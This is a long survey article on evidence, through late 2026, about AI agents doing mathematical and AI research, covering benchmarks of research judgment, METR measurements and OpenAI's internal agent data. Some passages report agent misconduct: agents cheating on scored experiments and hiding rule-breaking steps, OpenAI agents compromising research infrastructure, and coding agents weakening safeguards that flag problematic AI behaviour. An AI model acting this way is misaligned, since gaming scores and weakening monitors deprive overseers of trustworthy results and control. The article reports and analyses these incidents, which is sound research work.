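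M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich, agreed with the medalists about understanding but thought they should have criticized their own institutions. Universities count papers and journals compete for results, so Doğan argued that mathematicians had built a system that rewards output and were now blaming machines for being good at producing it. As a remedy, *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving a new and convincing explanation of why a result is true the kind of credit that has traditionally gone to proofs of open problems.

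De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and say that an argument is a proof only if people can share it and gain understanding from it. By that definition, Alpöge's 17 million lines are not yet a proof. The definition reasonably describes what mathematicians want, but it doesn't make the hypothesis any less certain. Anyone who needs the hypothesis to be true, for example to guarantee how fast an algorithm runs, can now rely on it.

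The disagreement affects how much of a mathematician's work AI can be said to have taken over. AI can now find out what is true on some of the hardest problems, but if the job includes making the result understandable, people were still doing much of it at the end of 2026. Experts worked through the proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, and Khanna, Putterman and Song simplified and clarified their model's algorithm. Doğan questioned whether AI would become extremely good at proving theorems yet remain fundamentally limited in other ways. The 250,000 unreadable pages about the Riemann hypothesis suggest that, for now, finding a proof and explaining it can be very different abilities.

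## 2026: tests of open-ended research and research judgment

The conjectures that AI proved in 2026 came with precise statements, and a proof checker could confirm the answers. Most research has neither advantage. A researcher has to turn a broad question into experiments, decide whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong, and judge when the work is good enough to stop. Several groups tested that year whether agents could do this. Most of the tests used AI research, where experiments need only computers. Agents did best when people had chosen both the problem and a way to score the result.

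### Inventing a method

For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built tasks from five papers that leading AI conferences had singled out in 2025. They kept each paper's data, scoring program and older methods for comparison, but removed its new method, so the agent had to invent its own. One task was to improve how a language model splits materials science texts into tokens, and another was to explain the predictions a model makes from data that change over time.

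An agent running GPT-5 tried each task three times, with one graphics chip and up to 24 hours per run. It beat the older methods in 1 of the 15 runs, by 11.5%. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 30%.

The tasks had 39 parts, most of which applied the same method to a different dataset. On average, the agent produced valid results, good or bad, for only 26.5% of these parts, and it stopped improving after about nine hours. Its one successful run also beat the solution in the published paper. The agent could sometimes do the work but not reliably, as with the rare successes that pass@k measures.

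Garikaparthi and colleagues found that the agent was impatient, managed its time and money badly, and trusted weak hypotheses too much. It also had trouble coordinating parallel experiments and ran out of context. Agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable. All three models date from 2025, so the success rate is weak evidence about later agents, but some of the same failures appeared in newer models.

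### Improving a single number

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* used a public contest in which people compete to train a small language model quickly. The model has 124 million parameters, and the goal is to bring its prediction error on new text below a fixed level in as few training steps as possible. Most improvements come from the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters. The agents started from a program that took 3,290 steps. The best human entry took 2,600, so Prime Intellect measured how much of the gap each agent closed:

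(3,290 − agent's steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)

Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, which closed 564/690 of the gap, or 81.7%. The company, which works on AI training, ran 153 attempts with 18 models. Each attempt had eight high-end chips and no internet access. These are the best results for some of the models:

| Model | Gap closed after one day | Gap closed in the end | Days of work |
|---|---|---|---|
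| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |

Almost all the models found the same good ideas, but the stronger ones tested them better. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one unlucky run, or after their own bug crashed the experiment. Stronger models reran tests with borderline results and returned to rejected ideas when other parts of the program changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that did harm separately but helped together.

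Prime Intellect had also given the agents a slightly wrong estimate of how much results varied by chance. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and most of the top results came from these runs.

Deciding which results to trust is part of research judgment, so the contest tests more than programming. But none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The agents knew that a better solution existed, and they could find out within hours, by running a new experiment, whether they were getting closer. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising, so a typical run would do worse than the results in the table.

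### Reducing measurable alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents the more useful goal of training small language models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking. For each behavior, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It could see what the other agents had tried.

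The score used three to five benchmarks for each behavior. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap to a perfect score the new method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't get a good score by improving results on only some of the benchmarks. The researchers also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

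The leading method for each behavior also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods covering seven of the behaviors. Each researcher had up to eight hours. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours of work on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas. The agents' winning score was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true quality, so the unseen benchmark is a better check than the winning score.

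The researchers then started 30 new runs from the human proposals and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own directions. The human ideas did not improve the results. This is some evidence that agents no longer need human advice on how to approach a problem of this kind, at least when they can test an idea in half an hour.

People still chose the behaviors and the benchmarks, and a second model checked the agents' code for cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, some built training data that imitated the benchmarks, and some hid a step that broke the rules. That rate is low, but an unsupervised agent running thousands of experiments would produce many false results unless something caught them.

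### Answering the questions of unpublished papers

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control those personas. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data receives data unlike its training data.

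The team calls this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't find the answer online, and the original authors, who have spent months on the question, review its work in detail. Each agent had six days, full internet access, $3,000 to run models, and additional computing power for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), they gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1.

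The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed earlier research, repaired broken computing setups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software around the model, grant an extra day and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The reviewers also found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

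The agents failed at deciding what to do with those hypotheses. The one studying personas planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tested its most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped each one when it failed, and wrote a paper about the negative result. After trying a few signals inside the model without success, it concluded that no such signal could help, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap."

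Both agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism. Their own review tool never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds of revision, and it found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised. But it listed the serious flaws among many minor ones, and the agents gave both kinds similar weight. They usually added caveats or narrowed their claims when they needed to run a better experiment. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent, and both exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

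The team found no significant reward hacking. The agents' results had little value, but the agents reported them honestly. They dropped attractive claims that their experiments did not support, and one found an error in its own statistics that had briefly seemed to reverse its conclusion.

Opus 4.8 found methods that beat experienced researchers' proposals in Chen and colleagues' study, where it received a score every half hour, but it couldn't produce a publishable paper in Kirgis and colleagues' study, where it had to decide for itself what counted as progress. A weaker model can't explain the difference, since both studies used Opus 4.8. The software around the agents also differed, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and OpenAI's own agent software.

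### How much two rejections show

The study covers two papers and five runs, including two pilots, which is too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review.

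The rejections are meaningful because they were not narrow and the reviewers pointed to specific problems, such as hand-picked data and conclusions that did not follow from the experiments. Both agents had six days, much less time than the original authors took, but they stopped considering their main options early and declared themselves finished before the deadline.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discuss how their own views could have biased the study's design and interpretation. They are known for their position on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the next AI systems, and they doubt that progress on checkable tasks will make AI advance explosively. They recruited collaborators with other views and published the reviews and most of the records. Toner and Newman, whose 2025 essays set out what to watch for, were among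 the coauthors. Kapoor and Narayanan also want people who disagree with them to join the core team of future studies.

The agents did worse than the coauthors had predicted. In a survey before the experiment, the coauthors' median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would receive at least a weak accept. Afterward they disagreed about why the agents failed. Some thought the agents lacked creativity, and others thought the agents had settled on a conclusion early and couldn't use criticism to revise it. Better software might fix the second problem, for example by making a new agent start again from the original question, but it would help less if the model had no better idea to try.

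### Choosing between research proposals

Writing a paper requires so many skills that a failure can be hard to trace to judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests only the ability to judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers rated them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements and revised their ratings. The team kept only ratings that the researchers were strongly confident in, which left 92 pairs.

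The team estimated that another human researcher would agree with these choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the test, agreed 60% of the time, or on about 55 of the 92 pairs. Random guessing would average 46 and would reach 55 or more about 4% of the time, so Fable 5 probably had some skill at the task, but not much.

Such differences compound when an agent has many ideas to choose from. Suppose it chooses among eight proposals in a three-round knockout, and each pairwise comparison has the same probability of being right. The best proposal wins 46% of the time if that probability is 77% (0.77³), and 22% of the time if it is 60%. Picking at random would find it 12.5% of the time.

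Fable 5 also came first in Prime Intellect's contest, so a model can be very good at improving a single number but only slightly better than chance at judging proposals.

TASTE measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones succeeded. A low score therefore does not prove that a model chose worse research, because a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. Restricting the test to confident ratings reduces this problem, but those ratings can still be wrong.

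In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature available in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with work that the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities in broad direction but were far behind in their choice of specific approaches. This comparison relies less on the opinions of a few raters, but it still rewards resemblance to human research, so a good idea that no one pursued would count against the model.

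### Choosing the next experiment

Models' research judgment looks much stronger when experimental results determine the score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight new research problems and let them design a series of experiments. The same separate agent wrote the code and reported the results for every model, so the models' programming skill had little effect on the comparison. Each model had to stop after 40 hours of computation on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever came first.

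Sherburn measured judgment by how much experimental computation a model saved compared with an expert. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the computation has a multiplier of 2. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two for each problem, and the model was compared with the best expert attempt on each. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost of the human attempts.

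The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, then every 3.0 months. But their final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends can differ because extra experiments bring diminishing gains. If doubling the computation adds two points to a score, a model that improves by six points has matched an eightfold increase in computation. The faster trend matters most to a company with too few chips to test all its ideas.

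This is the best evidence that agents can exercise research judgment, and it comes from a newer model than those in the shadow evaluations. But it covers only part of research judgment, because Sherburn defines research taste to include picking interesting problems, and the benchmark supplies the problem and the score. The models chose well among experiments whose results arrived within days, and eight problems are too few to show how widely that ability extends.

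### METR's November update

METR tracked the same split between checkable and open-ended work across several generations of models. In June, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no earlier public model had solved in METR's tests, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. By September, METR (2026) was testing Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a low-budget version of the training-speed contest and a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated.

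On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues published a broader update on public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than its original ones, as well as tasks that were more open-ended. The update showed that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

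METR first estimated that the time horizon doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its tasks in January, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, when increases in reinforcement learning would no longer be cheap. As of November 2026, METR's finding of continued exponential growth shows no clear sign of that slowdown.

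Models did worse on two tasks that depended on judgment. In one, they scored philosophical arguments and did not match human performance. In the other, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. The second test is realistic because METR's staff design evaluations themselves and know what they would use.

Newsroom America's statements about the second result are hard to reconcile. It reports that METR's staff did not consider any AI-designed evaluation useful, but also that newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar," up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These can both be true if an evaluation could meet the bar without being useful, for example if the bar was a competent draft that no one at METR would choose to run. On that reading, the models had improved but had not yet saved METR any work. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests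 and was not surprised by the results.

Models still advanced on tasks with clear scores. In an evaluation published the same month, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks, mainly because of its strong result in the low-budget training contest. But METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. It formed that view in September, before completing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on much more of the company's internal information.

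### Hard to train, or hard to measure?

One explanation for these results is that research judgment is hard to train, because it may take months to learn whether a research question was a good choice. Developers could use a model as the judge, as they do with rubrics, but a judge that is right 60% of the time gives a weak signal. Taking a majority of 25 judgments would raise accuracy to about 85% if the mistakes were independent, but a single model tends to repeat its mistakes, so training would reinforce them along with the good judgment.

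Trends across benchmarks are consistent with this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and companies had focused their training. Epoch AI cautioned that progress might not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

The other explanation is that judgment is improving and the tests can't detect it. TASTE has 92 pairs, the shadow evaluations used two papers, and both rely on human opinion. TasteVal measures results instead, and on it the best model beat the experts. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

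Poor measurement can't explain every failure. Anyone could see that an agent had stopped exploring after 5 of its planned 42 hours, left most of its budget unspent or written too many pages. These failures may not last long, because a program can check for them and developers can train against them. It is much harder to reward an agent for knowing that a failed test was too small to count against a good idea, because someone has to run the larger test to check.

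The two problems also have a common cause. When results arrive quickly and reliably, developers can use them both to train a model and to measure it, so we can't tell whether TasteVal succeeded because of better training or better measurement. Separating the two would require a slower experiment. Models and human researchers could choose among the same proposals, and the experimenters could then carry out all of them and compare the choices with what the projects eventually produced. If the models' choices did as well as the researchers', the low scores on TASTE would mostly reflect a difference in preferences. If they did worse, the models would still lack something their training had not taught them.

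## Autumn 2026: agents doing research inside OpenAI and Google

Outside researchers can test agents on only a few projects at a time. AI companies have much more evidence because their staff give agents real research work every day and the companies keep records of it. OpenAI published some of these records in September and November 2026, and Google released comparable data that autumn. Agents were completing a growing share of research tasks without help, but far less reliably than one would expect from METR's time horizons.

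### What outsiders could not see

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on how far AI could automate AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that people outside the AI companies depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. Companies often had little reason to collect the data, and publishing some of it could help competitors. A company seeking investors might also publish only the figures that supported its story.

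Benchmarks did not fill the gap. The group described AI research as a ladder rising from engineering, through running experiments, to generating ideas and setting strategy. It knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, although tests such as TASTE and TasteVal began to cover ideas later in 2026. It therefore proposed indicators from inside the companies, including these:

| Indicator | What it might show |
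|---|---|
| Size of the tasks people delegate, and how often they step in | How much agents can do alone |
| Share of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author | Who has the ideas |
| Computation spent on experiments designed mainly by AI | How far managers trust agents' research judgment |
| Hiring of scientists in place of junior engineers | Which work the company expects to automate |
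| New kinds of work for human researchers | Whether people stay necessary as automation spreads |
| Gap between the best internal and public models | How much ability outsiders cannot see |

Toner and colleagues also warned that such data might not settle the argument, because people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can each explain away a surprise. In 2025 models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Some participants could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, and others as a fault in the models' software tools that developers would soon fix. If AI automates more research tasks, people who expect fast progress think this will speed up the automation of the rest. People who expect slow progress reply that those tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so AI is only reaching the hard ones sooner.

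### OpenAI's September report

On September 6, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor in its research organization. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'.

This figure measures how long agents run, including time they spend on mistakes. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that it equals 24.8 hours of running time per human workday, spread over many agents working in parallel, so it does not mean that one agent does three days of research in a day.

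Use was also very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. Fortune (2026) describes a few users as comfortable running many agents and most as more hesitant.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output into tasks from Epoch AI's six phases of AI research. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. That fraction probably understates planning, since a decision about what to study can take one sentence and the resulting code thousands of lines. But OpenAI also said that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

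Some of the best evidence that the agents were useful is that researchers at OpenAI asked colleagues for help less often. Several teams had held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI did not know of any other human-run channel the questions had moved to. Nobody had set these numbers as a target, so they are harder to inflate than a count of agents or lines of code.

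Agents still often needed help with longer work. Humans intervened at least once in more than half of the completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### Success without help

OpenAI published a second report on November 18, with estimates of how often agents completed tasks without any intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates:

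| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models and delivers their answers to users.

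*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) overstates the second result by calling it a 75% failure rate and a weakness in core software engineering. The 75% includes tasks that agents finished with some human help, and inference code is only one specialized kind of software.

The low rate is still surprising if what matters most is how easily a program can check the result, because a program can test whether inference code works and how fast it runs. But this code may be hard because it has to run efficiently across many chips, its tests may be slow, and it probably depends on private systems that don't appear in public text.

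By October, agents were running for a total of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. The value of the median researcher's daily use had risen to $2,400, although EconoTimes notes that part of the increase may come from a move to more expensive models.

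The forum user Grendel1209 (2026) pointed out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's charts showed lines of code per contributor rising steeply, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled off. One possible reason is a shortage of chips. If every chip is busy, writing the code for an experiment faster only puts it in the queue sooner. In September OpenAI had reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter, but its computing capacity had also grown a lot since 2025, so agents may not have caused that increase.

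OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its staff about the agents. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. If 60% of a team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, the labor uplift (the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' effective work) is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. This estimate may be unreliable because the question was hypothetical and people can misjudge how AI affects their work, as the programmers in METR's first trial did when they believed that AI had sped them up but it had slowed them down.

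In interviews, staff complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop." They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Toner and colleagues wanted to count contributions of this kind. The few examples from interviews suggest that agents were beginning to contribute to the Design phase as well as the Build and Run phases, but don't show how common this was. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

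### How the success rates could mislead

For the September report, OpenAI used an agent to classify its researchers' sessions with other agents. The agent labeled whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated its method for the November report, so the success rates in the two reports are not directly comparable.

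Leaving out uncertain outcomes can greatly distort a success rate. If 35 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 30 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The unclear cases probably include much of the open-ended work, such as deciding what an odd result means. If the November method also leaves them out, its rates mainly cover the parts of research that are easier to check.

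OpenAI itself warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October. The rates for monitoring and inference code show how large this effect could be. Suppose that agents do only these two kinds of work and do not improve at either:

| Share of monitoring tasks | Share of inference code tasks | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 0.3 × 79% + 0.7 × 25% = 41% |
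| 50% | 50% | 52% |
| 70% | 30% | 63% |

The overall rate rises by 22 points only because people delegate more of the work that agents already do well. The real mix of tasks is much more varied, but monitoring was one of the categories that grew notably between January and August. Sorting tasks by length does not remove the problem, because watching a training run for five hours and writing difficult code for five hours are in the same length band.

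The success rate may also stay flat while agents improve, if people give them harder problems as they get better. In September OpenAI reported that its researchers were giving agents longer and more high-level tasks.

How often researchers intervene also depends on how closely they watch. A researcher watching one agent may correct small mistakes that the agent would have fixed by itself, and the task then no longer counts as unaided. The same researcher will interrupt less when five agents are running. Some of the increase in unaided success may therefore come from people paying less attention to each agent, although they would also miss some failures they could have prevented.

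OpenAI could separate these effects by giving October's agents a sample of March's tasks, with the files as they were in March. Until someone does this, the doubling on two-to-four-hour tasks is good evidence that researchers were getting more finished work from agents, but weaker evidence of how much the agents themselves improved.

### Does the research intern exist?

OpenAI defines its automated research intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks, some of which take a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result itself.

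The success rates above stop at eight hours, so they do not test the claim directly. A rough estimate is possible with the curve METR uses for time horizons. The bands have geometric midpoints of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Drawing the curve through the two rates for each month gives these results:

| Task length | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 81% |
| 1 hour | 46% | 63% |
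| 2.8 hours (OpenAI's rate) | 23% | 46% |
| 5.7 hours (OpenAI's rate) | 13% | 35% |
| 24 hours, or three workdays | 3% | 17% |

On this estimate, agents in October would complete about one in six three-day tasks without help. The estimate extrapolates well beyond the data, and real success could fall off faster on tasks that need sustained judgment.

The definition does allow human direction. On the four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report, more than half of successes involved an intervention, so the total success rate was more than twice the unaided rate. At the same ratio, the total success rate on three-day tasks would be above a third. An intern like that would be useful, but someone would have to supervise it regularly and check all of its work.

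OpenAI's claim is therefore plausible by its own definition, which requires only that the system can do some tasks of this length. This is much weaker than claiming that the system does intellectual work on its own, because people choose the problem, define it well enough to delegate, and often step in along the way. The automated AI researcher that OpenAI next aims to build, by March 2028, would also work under human supervision.

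How long people can leave agents alone also depends on what the agents do besides their assigned tasks. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. EconoTimes cites a later incident report in which OpenAI described two internal coding agents weakening safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. A success rate doesn't measure such behavior, because an agent may complete its task and still cause damage elsewhere.

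### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to challenge forecasts based on time horizons. Naam compared the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside the two companies with the length that METR's chart would imply. Google's data came from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

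METR had not measured all the relevant models, so Naam's comparison relied on METR horizons estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For matching models, the estimated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's.

Naam also estimated that the best model available on September 1 would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. The curve drawn through OpenAI's October rates gives a similar horizon of about 16 minutes, or between 12 and 21 minutes allowing for rounding in those rates.

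The twelve-minute figure is compatible with agents finishing nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks, because agents' success rate inside OpenAI falls slowly as tasks get longer. They fail at a fair number of short tasks and succeed at a fair number of long ones, so the 50% horizon on the same curve is about 2.2 hours, eight times the 80% horizon. On METR's tasks the ratio was usually between four and six.

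Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favoring tasks that a program can score as a success or failure, while real research is messier. His explanation fits METR's finding that agents do worse when people judge their work as a whole. He credits METR with understanding the gap and trying to close it.

### Objections to the comparison

Naam lists three objections from critics: the capabilities index may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

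The objection about the index is reasonable, because the 26.7-hour horizon is an extrapolation. METR has said that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The 80% horizons are also uncertain. Jonas Moss argued that METR overstated them about tenfold, and if he is right, much of the 33-fold gap comes from how METR fitted its curve. That would support Naam's view that the chart misleads at 80%, but the gap would be weaker evidence about how benchmarks differ from real work.

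A lead by Anthropic can explain only part of the gap. The best model's estimated horizon is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which may be partly because the best model belongs to another company. But the estimate for a matching model is still 33 times OpenAI's figure, which leaves 71% of the larger gap on a logarithmic scale. Naam wrote that he used little data from Anthropic because the company had not released anything as detailed as OpenAI had.

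Impossible tasks could greatly shorten a model's 80% horizon. In daily work, a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to find an improvement that does not exist. METR's tasks include few like these, because people have completed most of them. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes, and that 15% of tasks at every length are then made impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the model must succeed at 94% of the possible ones (0.80/0.85). Its 80% horizon falls to about 10 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls to about 2 hours 40 minutes. If more than 20% of tasks at every length are impossible, the model has no 80% horizon.

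This makes 80% a poor threshold for comparing real work with a benchmark unless someone removes the impossible tasks or measures how well people do on the same requests. The failures still matter, because a good researcher recognizes when a request can't succeed and explains why, and an agent working alone would have to do the same.

OpenAI and METR may also measure human time differently. METR timed people who were new to a project, and on METR's own code they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the code, a task it puts at 12 minutes might take METR's testers 1 to 3.6 hours. That alone would shrink the gap from 33-fold to between 2- and 7-fold. This correction is uncertain because nobody has timed people on OpenAI's tasks, but it would apply even if the agents performed equally well.

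Naam also argued that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The curves drawn through OpenAI's rates for March and October are consistent with this at 80%, where the horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. But the 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, or 2.6-fold in seven months. METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days since 2023 would give a 3.1-fold increase over the same period, and its longer-run doubling time of 196 days would give 2.1-fold.

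Some of that growth may come from changes in what researchers delegated. But if the rates are roughly right, agents inside OpenAI improved at long tasks about as fast as METR's trend implies, while remaining unreliable at short ones. Researchers who can check the results benefit immediately from the improvement on long tasks, but an agent that has to complete dozens of steps without anyone checking depends much more on reliability on short ones.

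## November 2026: is AI speeding up AI research at Anthropic?

OpenAI's records show how much work its agents finish, but not whether the company produces better models sooner. In an assessment published on November 5, 2026, METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI.

### One scale for many benchmarks

METR's main public evidence comes from a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly and the score stops rising. Epoch AI therefore estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time. In its basic form, the index predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

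score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. It can then compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models connect those benchmarks.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and a is 0.1 for both:

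| Model's capability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 12% |
| 140 | 73% | 27% |
| 150 | 88% | 50% |
| 160 | 95% | 73% |

Going from 150 to 160 on the index adds only 7 points on the easy benchmark but 23 on the hard one. The index's formula counts this as the same amount of progress as going from 130 to 140, so a claim that progress is "twice as fast" on the index depends partly on the formula.

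Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, with scores for unreleased models. Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR could place these models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access to them.

### What METR examined and found

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on training methods, computing power, staffing and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic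 is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimates varied with the analysis:

| Basis | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
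|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable versions of that analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |

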